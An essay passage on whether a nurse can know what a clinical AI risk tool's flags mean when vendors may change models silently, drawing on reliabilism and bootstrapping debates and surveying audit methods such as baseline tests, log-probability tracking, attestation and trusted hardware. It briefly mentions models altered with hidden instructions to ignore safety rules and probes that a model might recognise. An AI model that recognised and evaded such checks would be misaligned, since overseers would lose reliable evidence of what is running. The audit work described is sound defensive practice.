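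The nurse also doesn't know the risk exactly. Dretske wrote that nobody hesitates to say that a boiler attendant who consults the gauge knows the pressure. Suppes objected that an estimate is what matters for such quantities, and that knowledge of them can be partial and subject to error. If the hospital's trial covered only 1,000 patients, its result of 18 in 67 is compatible with a true rate from about 18% to 39%. At best, then, the nurse knows that the risk is in that range, and the silent change would still put it outside the range.

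A defender of the weak conclusion can reply that a source gives knowledge only to people who know the source is reliable. *The Problem of Easy Knowledge* quotes this principle from a 2002 article by the philosopher Stewart Cohen. Under this principle, the nurse would lack knowledge, but so would nearly everyone else, because it leads to the same kind of regress as the demand to check every reference. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* lists Goldman, Dretske and seven other philosophers who reject the principle. They allow what Cohen calls basic knowledge, which people get from a source before they know the source is reliable.

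Reliabilists usually add that the believer must have no defeaters, meaning reasons to doubt the belief. *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* includes this condition in its definition of a justified belief. If a colleague tells the nurse that the flags have been strange since Tuesday, she no longer knows what they indicate, even if the colleague is mistaken.

It is also unclear which process has to be reliable. The nurse is reading this tool's flags this month, which is a reliable process if the tool hasn't drifted, but is also reading the outputs of commercial AI tools on the assumption that they haven't changed since approval, which may well be an unreliable one. Philosophers have no agreed way to choose the right type of process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes global reliability, which a type of process has across many or all of its uses, from local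 reliability, which concerns situations close to the actual one. Local reliability is more promising here because it depends on whether the nurse could easily have been wrong.

### Painted mules

Dretske had already considered this kind of possibility in *Epistemic Operators* (1970). A father takes his son to the zoo, sees striped animals in a pen marked "Zebras", and tells the boy that they are zebras. Most people would say he knows this. But if they are zebras, they are not mules the zoo has cleverly painted, and he has no evidence that they aren't painted mules. Painted mules would have the same stripes, and he hasn't examined the animals or questioned the keepers.

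Dretske concludes that the father knows the animals are zebras but doesn't know that they aren't painted mules. This means giving up closure, the principle that if you know one thing, and know that another follows from it, you know the other thing too. Dretske argues by analogy with explanation. Brenda's being full explains why she didn't order dessert. It doesn't explain why she didn't order some and throw it at the waiter, although she can't have done that if she ordered none. He thinks an explanation holds only relative to a set of relevant alternatives, which he defines as those that might have come about in the circumstances if the actual state of affairs hadn't. He thinks the same is true of knowledge.

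With the same patients as in the trial, a flag in the hospital indicates a 27% risk only if the vendor hasn't made the change that halves that figure. Dretske could say that the nurse knows what the flag indicates but doesn't know that the vendor hasn't made the change. She could then have the knowledge that point (c) of Article 14 seems to call for without having what point (a) requires.

Many philosophers are unwilling to give up closure, because it sounds absurd to say "I know what this flag indicates, but for all I know the vendor has changed what it indicates." Stine (1976) kept closure and argued that painted mules are not a relevant alternative in normal zoos, which she calls "zoos of integrity". A visitor to such a zoo can know that the animals aren't painted mules without any special evidence. Jonathan Vogel also disputes Dretske's counterexample, arguing that the father has ordinary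 background evidence about what zoos do. On either view, whether the nurse can know that the flag's meaning is unchanged depends on what vendors do.

### Barn facades

Goldman's best-known example shows how a possibility becomes relevant. Henry is driving through the countryside and points out a barn to his son. It is a barn, and he can see it clearly, so he seems to know what it is. But the district he has just entered is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry doesn't know about them, and by chance he hasn't passed one yet. Most people who hear about the facades no longer want to say that he knows it is a barn, although his belief is still true and his evidence is the same.

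Goldman proposes that a person knows something only if he can distinguish the actual situation from every relevant possible situation in which it is false. A facade was always possible, but the facades in the district make that possibility relevant. He doesn't settle how near they must be, and asks whether it would matter if they existed only in Sweden, or if only one had ever existed there. He suggests that people tend to treat an alternative as relevant if it is likely, if it resembles the actual situation, or if someone has just mentioned it. He is inclined to think that the word "know" doesn't determine one correct set of alternatives. If so, an auditor who has just read about silent updates may say that the nurse doesn't know the system is unchanged, and a colleague may say that she does, without either being mistaken.

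Even so, drift is usually a nearby possibility, like a barn facade, rather than a remote one, like a painted mule. A zoo has little to gain from painting mules and would be embarrassed if anyone found out. A vendor has everyday reasons to change a tool, such as saving money or fixing a fault, and may have no duty to tell the ward. If the hospital runs the tool on a disconnected computer whose software only the safety committee can alter, an unannounced change by the vendor becomes more remote, like a facade in Sweden, but a change in the patients is still a nearby possibility.

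Goldman's test also lets the nurse ignore some kinds of drift. A possibility can stop her from knowing that her reading is true only if the reading would be false in it, so security patches that don't change the flags don't matter, however many there are. The silent change doesn't stop her from knowing something coarse, such as that flagged patients are at higher risk than unflagged ones, but it can stop her from knowing anything as precise as 18% to 39%.

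To undermine her knowledge, the possibility must also look the same to her as the actual situation. In Goldman's example, Oscar sees a dachshund and believes it is a dog. Wolves roam the area, and Oscar would mistake a wolf for a dog, but he still knows that the dachshund is a dog because a wolf would look quite different. Similarly, a nurse who would misread the color-coded scores planned for the next version of the tool can still know what today's flags indicate.

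Drift may be a relevant possibility even if it is unlikely. In one of Dretske's examples, you see Jimmy come through the door, but he has a twin, Johnny, who rarely gets home this early. Dretske thinks that as long as Johnny is a relevant possibility, you can't know by looking that it is Jimmy, even if it is extremely unlikely to be Johnny. By that standard, a nurse might not know what a flag indicates even if there were only a 5% chance that the vendor had changed the tool.

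### The driver and the fuel gauge

If basic knowledge is possible, the nurse seems able to use it to get something much better. Vogel raised this problem in 2000 with the example of a driver, Roxanne, which Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, restates. Her fuel gauge is reliable, but she has never checked it and has no reason to believe either that it is reliable or that it isn't. She reasons as follows:

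1. The gauge reads "full".
2. So the tank is full.
3. So the gauge is right this time.
4. She does the same on many other days and never finds an error.
5. So the gauge is reliable.

Roxanne has only looked at the gauge over and over, and a gauge that always read a quarter too high would have produced the same perfect record. Yet each step of her reasoning looks fine to a reliabilist. The gauge is reliable, so when it reads full, she knows the tank is full. She can also see the reading, so she knows that it matches the tank. She then infers from the perfect record, by ordinary induction, that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this reasoning bootstrapping, and the broader difficulty the problem of easy knowledge. Roxanne could have run a real test at the filling station. If the gauge reads one quarter and her 60-liter tank takes 45 liters, that supports the gauge, because the tank might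 have taken only 30, which would have shown the reading was wrong.

A nurse would be bootstrapping if she inferred from the tool's flag that the patient in bed 12 was at high risk, concluded that the tool was right about bed 12, and after 800 such flags decided that the tool must be sound. Few people would say this aloud, but an organization can do it unnoticed. Suppose staff write "high risk" on a patient's chart whenever the tool raises a flag. At the end of the year, an auditor compares the flags with the charts and finds that they always agree. The auditor would have found the same agreement after the silent change, because the charts only repeat the flags.

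An overseer who says that the outputs "have all looked normal" has slightly better grounds, because such a record is evidence against the more obvious changes, as the likelihood ratios showed.

### Cohen's statement of the problem and the responses to it

Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, begins with two principles that seem reasonable. The first is that people can't have justified beliefs from perception unless they already have a justified belief that perception is reliable. The second is that they can't have a justified belief that perception is reliable unless they already have justified beliefs from perception. Together these imply that nobody has any justified beliefs from perception. Giving up the first principle allows bootstrapping, which Cohen illustrates with a man who tests his own color vision by looking at colored cards, judging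 each one by how it looks, and concluding that he never makes a mistake. Giving up the second means that people have some reason to trust perception before they have any evidence about it.

Some philosophers accept at least part of the bootstrapping argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, William Alston held that a source's own track record can justify belief in its reliability, provided that people don't first need a justified belief that it is reliable. *Easy Knowledge Revisited* (2025) explains that this view is attractive because it is hard to see why a legitimate method couldn't be used to certify itself. Cohen objects that the man with the cards knows before he starts that he will pass his own color vision test, so passing it can't confirm anything. Titelbaum calls the bootstrapping approach "no-lose epistemology". In *Bootstrap and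 rollback* (2012), Kallestrup also finds recent attempts to accept bootstrapped knowledge inadequate.

Others try to block the last step. Vogel proposes that a rule for forming beliefs can't be used to justify the belief that the rule itself is reliable. Cohen replies that if this circularity is the problem, it should already be a problem when the man uses his color vision to establish its perfect record. Jonathan Weisberg proposes a "no feedback" rule. Roughly, a person can't use intermediate conclusions drawn from the starting premises to reach a conclusion that those premises don't support by themselves. Cohen points out that under this rule the man could know that a card looks red and is red without knowing that its apparent color matches its actual color. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) argues that Weisberg's ban is too broad and that milder restrictions are enough. Becker (2013), in *Why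 reliabilism does not permit easy knowledge*, blames the problem on too crude an understanding of "reliable".

Cohen's own answer is that every step is correct but the reasoning achieves nothing. If the man is entitled to infer that a card is red from the fact that it looks red, then before seeing any cards he is already entitled to believe that a card that looks red is red. Looking at the cards only tells him which colors they are. This answer implies that people have a reason, before any experience, to believe something that might have been false, and Cohen admits that this reason seems to come from nowhere. People may have such a reason to trust their eyesight, but it is hard to believe that anyone has one to trust a vendor's risk score, and the nurse's reason to trust the flags comes from the trial.

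One of Weisberg's examples fits the nurse better because it starts with good evidence. Starla knows that the *Times* is reliable. She reads the first sentence of today's paper, believes it, and becomes slightly more confident that the next sentence is true. Weisberg and Cohen agree that even this small increase is unjustified. Cohen explains that she already had reason to expect the first sentence to be true, whatever it turned out to be, and by reading it she learned only which sentence it was. In the same way, the trial gave the nurse reason to expect tonight's flags to be about as accurate as the trial's. When she sees a flag for bed 12, she learns something about that patient, but not whether the trial still applies.

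Everyone in this debate except those who accept bootstrapping agrees that Roxanne's record gives her no new reason to trust the gauge. They disagree about where her reasoning fails, but an overseer doesn't need to settle that. The nurse may have basic knowledge of what a flag indicates, but she can't learn that the tool hasn't drifted by collecting more flags.

Cohen's 2002 article offered another way to describe the nurse's position. *Easy knowledge* (2005) reports that the article relied on a distinction, introduced by Ernest Sosa, between animal and reflective knowledge. In Sosa's usage, animal knowledge comes from responding reliably to the world, while reflective knowledge also requires understanding why the source deserves trust. The nurse could have animal knowledge without reflective knowledge. That may be enough for deciding whom to visit, but an overseer also has to decide when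 to stop relying on the tool, and for that she needs reflective knowledge.

### Trust in speakers and trust in tools

People also rely on what others tell them without checking most of it. Tyler Burge argued in *Content Preservation* (1993) that people are entitled to accept something they understand and that someone presents as true, unless they have stronger reasons not to. The hearer doesn't first have to establish that the speaker is reliable. Elizabeth Fricker argued in *Against Gullibility* (1994) that such a general right would license gullibility. She thinks a hearer must monitor the speaker for signs of insincerity or incompetence. People mostly do this automatically, but they must be disposed to notice any such signs.

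If Burge's principle extends to AI tools, the nurse may trust a flag unless there is a stronger reason not to, but it is hard to say what counts as a stronger reason. Knowing that this vendor replaced the model twice last year without telling anyone probably counts. Knowing only that vendors sometimes change their tools probably doesn't, just as knowing that people sometimes lie isn't a reason to doubt the next person who speaks.

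Fricker's requirement is hard to meet with an AI tool. When a colleague reports that a patient looks unwell, the nurse can hear that he is unsure, see that he is exhausted, and remember that he qualified last month. A plausible flag from the tool gives her no such signs. She would also notice if a stranger took over her colleague's shifts, but a new model can replace the old one under the same name. She could still monitor the vendor by reading its release notes or asking about its past conduct, but that evidence doesn't come from the flags. Fricker's stricter standard seems better for AI tools. Burge's default is safer among people, who usually remain the same speakers from week to week.

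### How default trust decays

Even if the nurse starts with good reason to trust the tool, that reason gets weaker unless someone renews it. Suppose that material changes, meaning those that affect what a flag indicates, arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year. The probability that none has happened after t years is

P(no change) = e^(−λt)

If the tool changes once a year on average, a rate chosen only for illustration, the chance that it has not changed after six months is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. Counts of changes to AI services include some that may not affect behavior, so if a vendor makes six changes a year and one in six affects behavior, the relevant rate is one a year.

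| Material changes | No change after 1 month | After 6 months | After 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| One a year | 92% | 61% | 37% |
| Four a year | 72% | 14% | 2% |

The formula also assumes that a change is equally likely at any time. Real changes probably cluster, for instance when a vendor releases a new model and then has to correct it. The patient population may also change gradually, in which case there is no single moment when the tool stops being accurate. In either case, the chance that nothing has changed can only fall with time if nobody checks.

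If the tool changes once a year on average, the probability that it is still unchanged falls to 95% about 19 days after the last check and to 50% after a little over eight months. A new check that finds the tool unchanged brings the probability back to nearly 100%, but another month of ordinary flags doesn't if they would have looked the same after a change.

A nurse who took this into account would adjust her risk estimates. If every material change has the same effect as the silent change, then six months after the last check a flag has a 61% chance of indicating a 27% risk and a 39% chance of indicating a 13% risk, so her best estimate is about 22%. The correct figure is either 27% or 13%, but 22% is the reasonable one to act on when she doesn't know which. If the ward sends a doctor whenever the risk is above 10%, flagged patients get one with or without the adjustment. For unflagged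 patients, her estimate should rise from 0.2% to about 0.6%, which could justify checking on them more often.

The percentages in the table don't mark a point at which knowledge ends. Dretske would say even 99% isn't enough if the remaining 1% is a relevant possibility. Goldman's test allows for knowledge after a year if this vendor could not easily have changed the tool. The decay matters most to a nurse who knows nothing about how the vendor behaves, because time since approval is then her main evidence.

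### Which conclusion survives

The strong conclusion is false, since the man who looks at the stopped clock gets the time right. If reliabilists are right, the weak conclusion isn't always true, but it holds in many ordinary cases, when a material change could easily have happened without the overseer hearing of it, the outputs would look the same to her, and the change would make her reading false.

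| Situation | Is the nurse's reading of 27% correct? | Does she know it? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool and the patients have changed, and the effects cancel out | Yes | No |
| Nothing has changed, and a material change could not easily have happened | Yes | Yes, for a reliabilist |
| Nothing has changed, but the vendor often makes silent changes | Yes | No |
| The vendor has made the silent change | No | No |

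All four situations could look the same to the nurse. In the second, she may know what a flag indicates, but she can't tell that she is in that situation. If an inspector asks how she knows, she can only point to the original trial and to flags that would look the same in all four situations. A reliabilist doesn't require her to have an answer. The hospital should still be worried, because it has to decide whether to keep relying on her and can't base that decision on knowledge that nobody can identify.

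The second and third situations differ in what the vendor is free to do. A hospital could therefore give its nurses knowledge they now lack by preventing the vendor from changing the tool unannounced, even if the hospital never told the nurses it had done so.

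## What can serve as an independent reference

Most hospitals can't stop a vendor from changing a tool that runs on the vendor's servers, but they can try to find out when it has changed. They could compare the tool's behavior with a record made at approval, ask for proof of which software and model are running, or check its answers against patient outcomes.

### Comparison with a baseline sample

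The hospital's risk tool is easy to check if it always gives the same score for the same record. During the trial, the safety committee could write 200 made-up patient records and store the tool's score for each. Software could then send the same records through the tool every night, and a single different score would mean something had changed. This would expose the silent change on the first night, as long as some of the records had abnormal values for the garbled laboratory test.

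Language models often word the same answer differently each time, so a difference between two answers proves little. The usual solution is a two-sample test. For example, a hospital might ask a model to summarize one patient's notes four times at approval and four times today, and count the words:

- At approval: 112, 118, 121 and 125 words, an average of 119.
- Today: 131, 134, 140 and 143 words, an average of 137.

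The null hypothesis is that nothing has changed, so both sets come from the same distribution. The test statistic, a number that tends to be larger when the null hypothesis is false, is the difference between the averages, 18 words. To see whether 18 is surprisingly large, the hospital uses a permutation test, which pools the eight counts and splits them into two groups of four in every possible way. Only two of the 70 splits give a difference as large as 18 (the real split, and the same split with the groups swapped). If nothing had changed, all 70 would have been equally likely, so the p-value is 2/70, or 2.9%.

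The hospital raises an alarm if the p-value is below a limit, often 5%. That limit is the false-alarm rate, the share of tests that raise an alarm when nothing has changed. The test's power is the share that raise an alarm when something has changed. A false-alarm rate of 5% is too high for constant monitoring, since daily testing would produce about 18 false alarms a year and hourly testing about 438.

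Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied this kind of test to commercial language models. Their statistic compares whole answers instead of word counts. It measures how often two answers have the same token (a word or piece of a word) in the same position, and combines the averages as follows:

distance = agreement within set A + agreement within set B − 2 × agreement between A and B

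If two sets of answers come from the same model, answers from different sets should agree about as often as answers from the same set, so the distance between the sets should be close to zero. In simulations with ten answers to each of 25 prompts and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test's median power to detect changes such as quantization was 77.4%.

Unlike the nurse's flags, a test like this gives evidence whether or not it raises an alarm. If a hospital thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has changed, and the test has that power, an alarm raises the chance to about 63%, while the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 2.6%.

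In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, meaning particular models as offered by particular companies. The endpoints covered four of Meta's Llama models and nine companies. The reference was Meta's published weights, which the researchers ran themselves. Eleven endpoints differed from the reference. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI, and the paper declares this conflict of interest. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

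These audits tested whether a provider was running the model it advertised. To look for drift instead, a tester uses a baseline sample of the same endpoint's earlier answers as the reference.

### Tests that use a single token

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) made monitoring much cheaper by using probabilities instead of text. Before a language model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token, and some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. The researchers sent the single letter "x" as the prompt and requested one token in reply.

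The log probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the provider's machines process requests in batches of different sizes. The test therefore averages them over several requests. If aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the baseline, bᵢ is its average now, and n is the number of different tokens returned, the statistic is

S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

A permutation test then converts S into a p-value.

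Chauvin and colleagues compared methods by altering five small open models in 58 ways each. The smallest changes included a single step of further training. They scored each method by its AUC, the probability that the method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Average AUC | Cost of testing one endpoint hourly for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
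| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' test | 0.670 | $146 |

They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. The rate ranged from 2.2 at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI, Hyperbolic and DeepSeek, although they watched only one DeepSeek endpoint, for about a month. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with published weights, which users might expect to be more stable.

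No provider confirmed any of these changes. Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI didn't reply.

These rates show how quickly default trust in a real service might decay. At 0.86 changes a year, the chance that an endpoint is still unchanged after six months is about 65%, and at Fireworks' rate it is about 33%. OpenAI's record of no changes in 6.9 years of combined monitoring is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.43 a year, which would make the chance 80%. (This assumes that changes to different endpoints are independent, which they probably aren't.)

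For a hospital tool, these figures are only a rough guide. Some of the changes may not have mattered to any user. On one endpoint, the probabilities stayed the same and only the tokens attached to them changed, probably because of a superficial change to the software that converts tokens to text. The researchers compared each day's results with the previous day's and, to avoid false alarms, counted a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule could have missed a model that drifted a little each day.

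The method also needs a little cooperation from the provider, which must return log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, returned them.

### Border inputs

Chauvin also led work on a method that needs only text, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026). It uses the temperature setting, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most probable token, so most prompts get the same first token every time, even after a small change to the model. But for some prompts, which the researchers call border inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and tiny fluctuations in the computation decide which one appears.

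A small change to the model usually breaks the tie, and then the same token appears every time. The researchers prove that as the temperature approaches zero, a tied prompt's sensitivity to almost any small change in the model grows without limit, while an untied prompt's falls to zero.

To find border inputs, the tester sends many short prompts three times each and keeps those that get more than one answer. The tester then records 50 answers to each of these prompts as a baseline and later sends the same prompts again. The simplest version of the test reports a change if a token appears in only one of the two sets of answers.

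With two tied tokens, each answer is like a coin toss. If the model hasn't changed and the tester collects only three new answers, all three will be the same token one time in four, which looks like a broken tie. With ten new answers, this false alarm happens only 0.2% of the time. If the tie has broken, the test can miss it only if all 50 baseline answers were the token the model now always returns, which is practically impossible.

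The researchers use five prompts, collect three new answers to each, and average the differences. This achieved an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year for hourly testing. At the same price, the next best text-only method achieved 0.61.

The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had redirected the name of an older Mistral model to an entirely different one. Over a year, this would be about 2.4 changes per endpoint, nearly three times the rate in the earlier study, but 23 days is too short to establish a yearly rate.

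### Testing for a range of configurations

The tests described so far check for any systematic difference, but a hospital that has approved a range of configurations needs a test that ignores differences within that range.

String comparisons can be particularly sensitive to trivial differences. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer from a Mistral model. Gao and colleagues' test, which compares strings, raised an alarm every time, but this fell to 21% of the time when the researchers restored the space.

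Their own test needs an authentic copy of the model that the tester can run. For each of 100 ordinary prompts, the tester gets one answer from the service and 100 from the copy, then uses the copy to score how unexpected the words in each answer are. If the service is running the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank among the others, so the test checks whether the ranks are unevenly spread. Its false-alarm rate is set at 5%.

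Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power across every level of substitution, from a provider that never used the altered model to one that always did. The average was 86% to 90% for models with hidden instructions to ignore safety rules, and 39% to 64% for models quantized to 4 bits. For two of the three models quantized to 8 bits, it was 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, built the range into the null hypothesis. They listed between 16 and 19 legitimate configurations for each kind of test, with different temperatures, numerical precisions, default prompts and penalties for repetition. Their null hypothesis is that the service matches at least one of them. The tester needs the model's weights and 200 answers from the service, and proceeds as follows:

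1. Calculate how improbable each answer is for the claimed model, compared with that model's typical answers.
2. Adjust the assumed temperature until the answers are, on average, as probable as they should be. This removes differences that affect all the answers together.
3. Count the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable.
4. Raise an alarm if the count exceeds a limit that no configuration on the list exceeds more than 5% of the time.

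The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 endpoints that appeared to serve the advertised model. When a different model answered 10% of the requests, the test's power was at least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with a median of 99%. But it almost never detected the previous release of the same model when the answers were long and came from the developer's own platform.

When the list of legitimate configurations left out repetition penalties, the test raised false alarms on the model developer's own endpoint 27% of the time. But allowing a wider range of configurations makes real substitutions harder to detect. When Mei and colleagues adapted the two older tests to allow for the same range, neither detected a 10% substitution. A safety committee would face the same tradeoff when deciding which configurations to approve.

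A hospital rarely has a copy of its vendor's weights, so it would have to use a baseline sample or leave tests like these to the vendor or a regulator. Any behavioral test is also weaker if the provider or the model can recognize the probes.

### How attestation works

Attestation identifies the system directly instead of inferring its identity from its answers. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe how a provider could build a service that supports it. With details from later designs, the process is roughly this:

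1. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware whose memory the machine's operator can't read or alter. For a large model, this has to include both the main processor and the graphics chip.
2. As the machine starts, the hardware computes hashes of the core of the operating system and its startup files. A startup program then checks the disk.
3. The program that runs the model computes a hash of the weights as it loads them. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that a customer can trust this hash because the program that computed it is open source and the hardware has already measured it.
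4. The hardware signs a report that contains these hashes and a public key, which belongs to the program inside the protected environment.
5. The program signs each answer with the matching private key. In the design that *KNOX* (2026) describes, the record for each answer combines hashes of the weights, the input and the output, so a substituted model would show up.
6. The customer's software checks the signatures and compares the hashes with the values recorded at approval.

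A vendor can keep its model's weights secret and give a hospital only their hash. The hospital can then check whether the same weights are running as in the trial, though the hash doesn't show how good the model is.

A hardware signature for every answer would be slow, so *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights once at startup and uses one hardware signature to certify a key, which then signs the later answers. Its record also covers the system prompt, which matters because a hash of the weights alone would have missed both unauthorized changes to Grok.

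Attestation can also provide the connection between a system and its test results that Abraham and Bucknall found missing. In *Attestable Audit*'s design, a program in protected hardware runs a benchmark on the secret weights and ties the scores to a hash of those weights. A customer who later sees the same hash knows that the model answering is the one that produced those scores.

### Whom the overseer still has to trust

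Cai and colleagues say that attestation replaces trust in the provider's honesty with trust in the hardware manufacturer's integrity. A hospital would also depend on whoever inspected the open-source program, because a hash can confirm that a particular program is running but not that it has no faults. Ristea and Mavroudis add that attestation doesn't protect against a provider who controls the whole attestation infrastructure.

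A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust the hardware. The provider commits to a model in advance and then proves that each response came from it. These proofs have been slow to produce. Chauvin and colleagues mention a 2024 system that took several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) reports advances on a type of proof suited to this task. It also warns that judging a model's identity from its output alone is unreliable, even when the responses are good.

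### Deployments and costs

Companies are adopting protected hardware mainly to keep customers' data private. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere uses this hardware so that neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read what customers send. Cohere also plans to publish the software that runs its models so that independent auditors can inspect it.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that smaller providers such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice already advertise their use of protected hardware, and that OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private inference. Providers of this kind handle at most 0.5% of the roughly 25 trillion tokens OpenRouter processes each day.

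Protected hardware does not prevent all other security problems. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who used them. OpenRouter then disconnected three providers, and according to Miller one of them was apparently Phala, which runs only on protected hardware.

Miller also describes public logs that keep old attestations, so an auditor can later check what was running on a particular day. A hospital could use such a log to investigate a case in which the tool missed a patient's deterioration three weeks earlier.

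The loss of speed can now be small. Cai and colleagues found that on an NVIDIA H100 chip handling 64 requests at once, protection reduced total output per second by less than 3%, although the first token took 16% longer to arrive. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports overheads of less than 10% on the same type of chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Confidential.ai, 2026) reports a loss of 1% to 3% on the newer B200 with careful configuration, but 30% to 40% with standard software.

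The main obstacle for a hospital is that the vendor has to agree to it. If the vendor built its tool on another company's model, that company has to agree too. If a tool is small enough to run on the hospital's own computers, the hospital's engineers can compute the hashes themselves, so they don't need special hardware.

### What each reference establishes

If the hashes match, the measured parts of the configuration are the same as at approval. If the made-up patients get the same scores as before, the tool behaves the same way on those records. Neither result shows whether the flags are correct, which the hospital can find out only by following up patients.

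| What happens | Do the hashes change? | Do the made-up patients' scores change? | Does following up patients reveal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A security patch leaves the flags as they were | Yes | No | There is nothing to reveal |
| The silent change garbles a laboratory input | Yes | Yes | Probably, after about 57 flagged patients |
| An update treats 100-year-olds as newborns | Yes | Only if one of the made-up patients is that old | Almost never |
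| The laboratory starts sending its results late | No | No | Probably, if the flags become less accurate |
| Fewer of the ward's patients deteriorate | No | No | Probably |

The last two rows show how an unchanged system can mislead when conditions change. If half as many patients now deteriorate, a flag indicates a lower risk, but the hashes still match and all 200 made-up patients still get their old scores. A nurse who took these results as confirmation of the 27% figure would overestimate the risk indicated by every flag.

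A statistical test can also detect changes too small to matter. If an update raises the number of flags from 67 to 68 per 1,000 patients, a comparison of about a million patients before the update with a million after it would probably find a statistically significant difference, even though the nurse would see only about one extra flag a month.

A large difference in wording may have little effect on accuracy. On a set of programming problems, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate correlation (R² = 0.392) between the distance separating two endpoints' outputs and the difference in their accuracy. Some pairs were far apart because the two endpoints gave different wrong answers.

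It is therefore better to decide beforehand which changes matter and test for those. Gao and colleagues point out that a tester could compare only whether each answer passes an automatic check, so that the test detects changes in accuracy but not in style. The hospital could likewise raise an alarm only when a made-up patient's score crosses the alert threshold. This would reduce pointless alarms, but the hospital could miss a gradual change until some patients had already crossed the threshold.

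### When to record the baseline

A baseline shows only whether the system has changed since someone recorded the baseline. If the vendor made the silent change in June and the hospital recorded its baseline in September, the baseline would include the garbled laboratory input. The nightly comparison would raise an alarm only when the vendor repaired the fault. Hashes recorded in September would have the same problem.

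Regularly replacing the baseline can also hide drift. If the hospital compared each month's scores only with the previous month's, a score that rose by one point a month would be 12 points too high after a year, but each comparison would show a rise of only one point.

The hospital should therefore record the hashes and the made-up patients' scores during the trial in which it tracks what happens to flagged patients. If it didn't record them then, it can still record a baseline now, but it also has to run a new trial, because the old 27% figure may describe a different version of the tool.

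### What the nurse would need to see

A nurse in the middle of a shift doesn't have time to interpret p-values. She needs to know what a flag indicates now and whether anyone has confirmed it recently. The clinical safety officer needs the evidence behind that. The hospital tool's screen could show something like this:

| On the screen | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|
| About 1 in 4 flagged patients deteriorate within 24 hours | The trial, updated with recent outcomes |
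| Approved version running, confirmed at 06:00 today | Attestation, or the hospital's own hashes |
| Test patients: 200 of 200 scores as at approval | The nightly comparison |
| Recent flagged patients: 15 of 57 deteriorated | Follow-up, corrected for cases that doctors prevented |
| Recent unflagged patients: 1 of 370 deteriorated | Follow-up |

The nurse could always see the first two lines and open the others when she wants them. The dates matter because confirmation gets weaker with age. If a check doesn't run, the screen should show that instead of the last good result.

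When a check finds a change, the screen should stop showing "1 in 4" until someone has worked out the new figure. Adding a warning beside the old figure isn't enough, because the nurse might keep using it. The screen also has to show a warning that covers patients without flags, which could be an instruction to assess every patient without relying on the tool until the safety officer has looked into the change.

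The hospital's own software should run the checks and display the results. If the vendor's software did this, the message "approved version running" would come from the same system the nurse is trying to check, and a faulty update could leave it on the screen.
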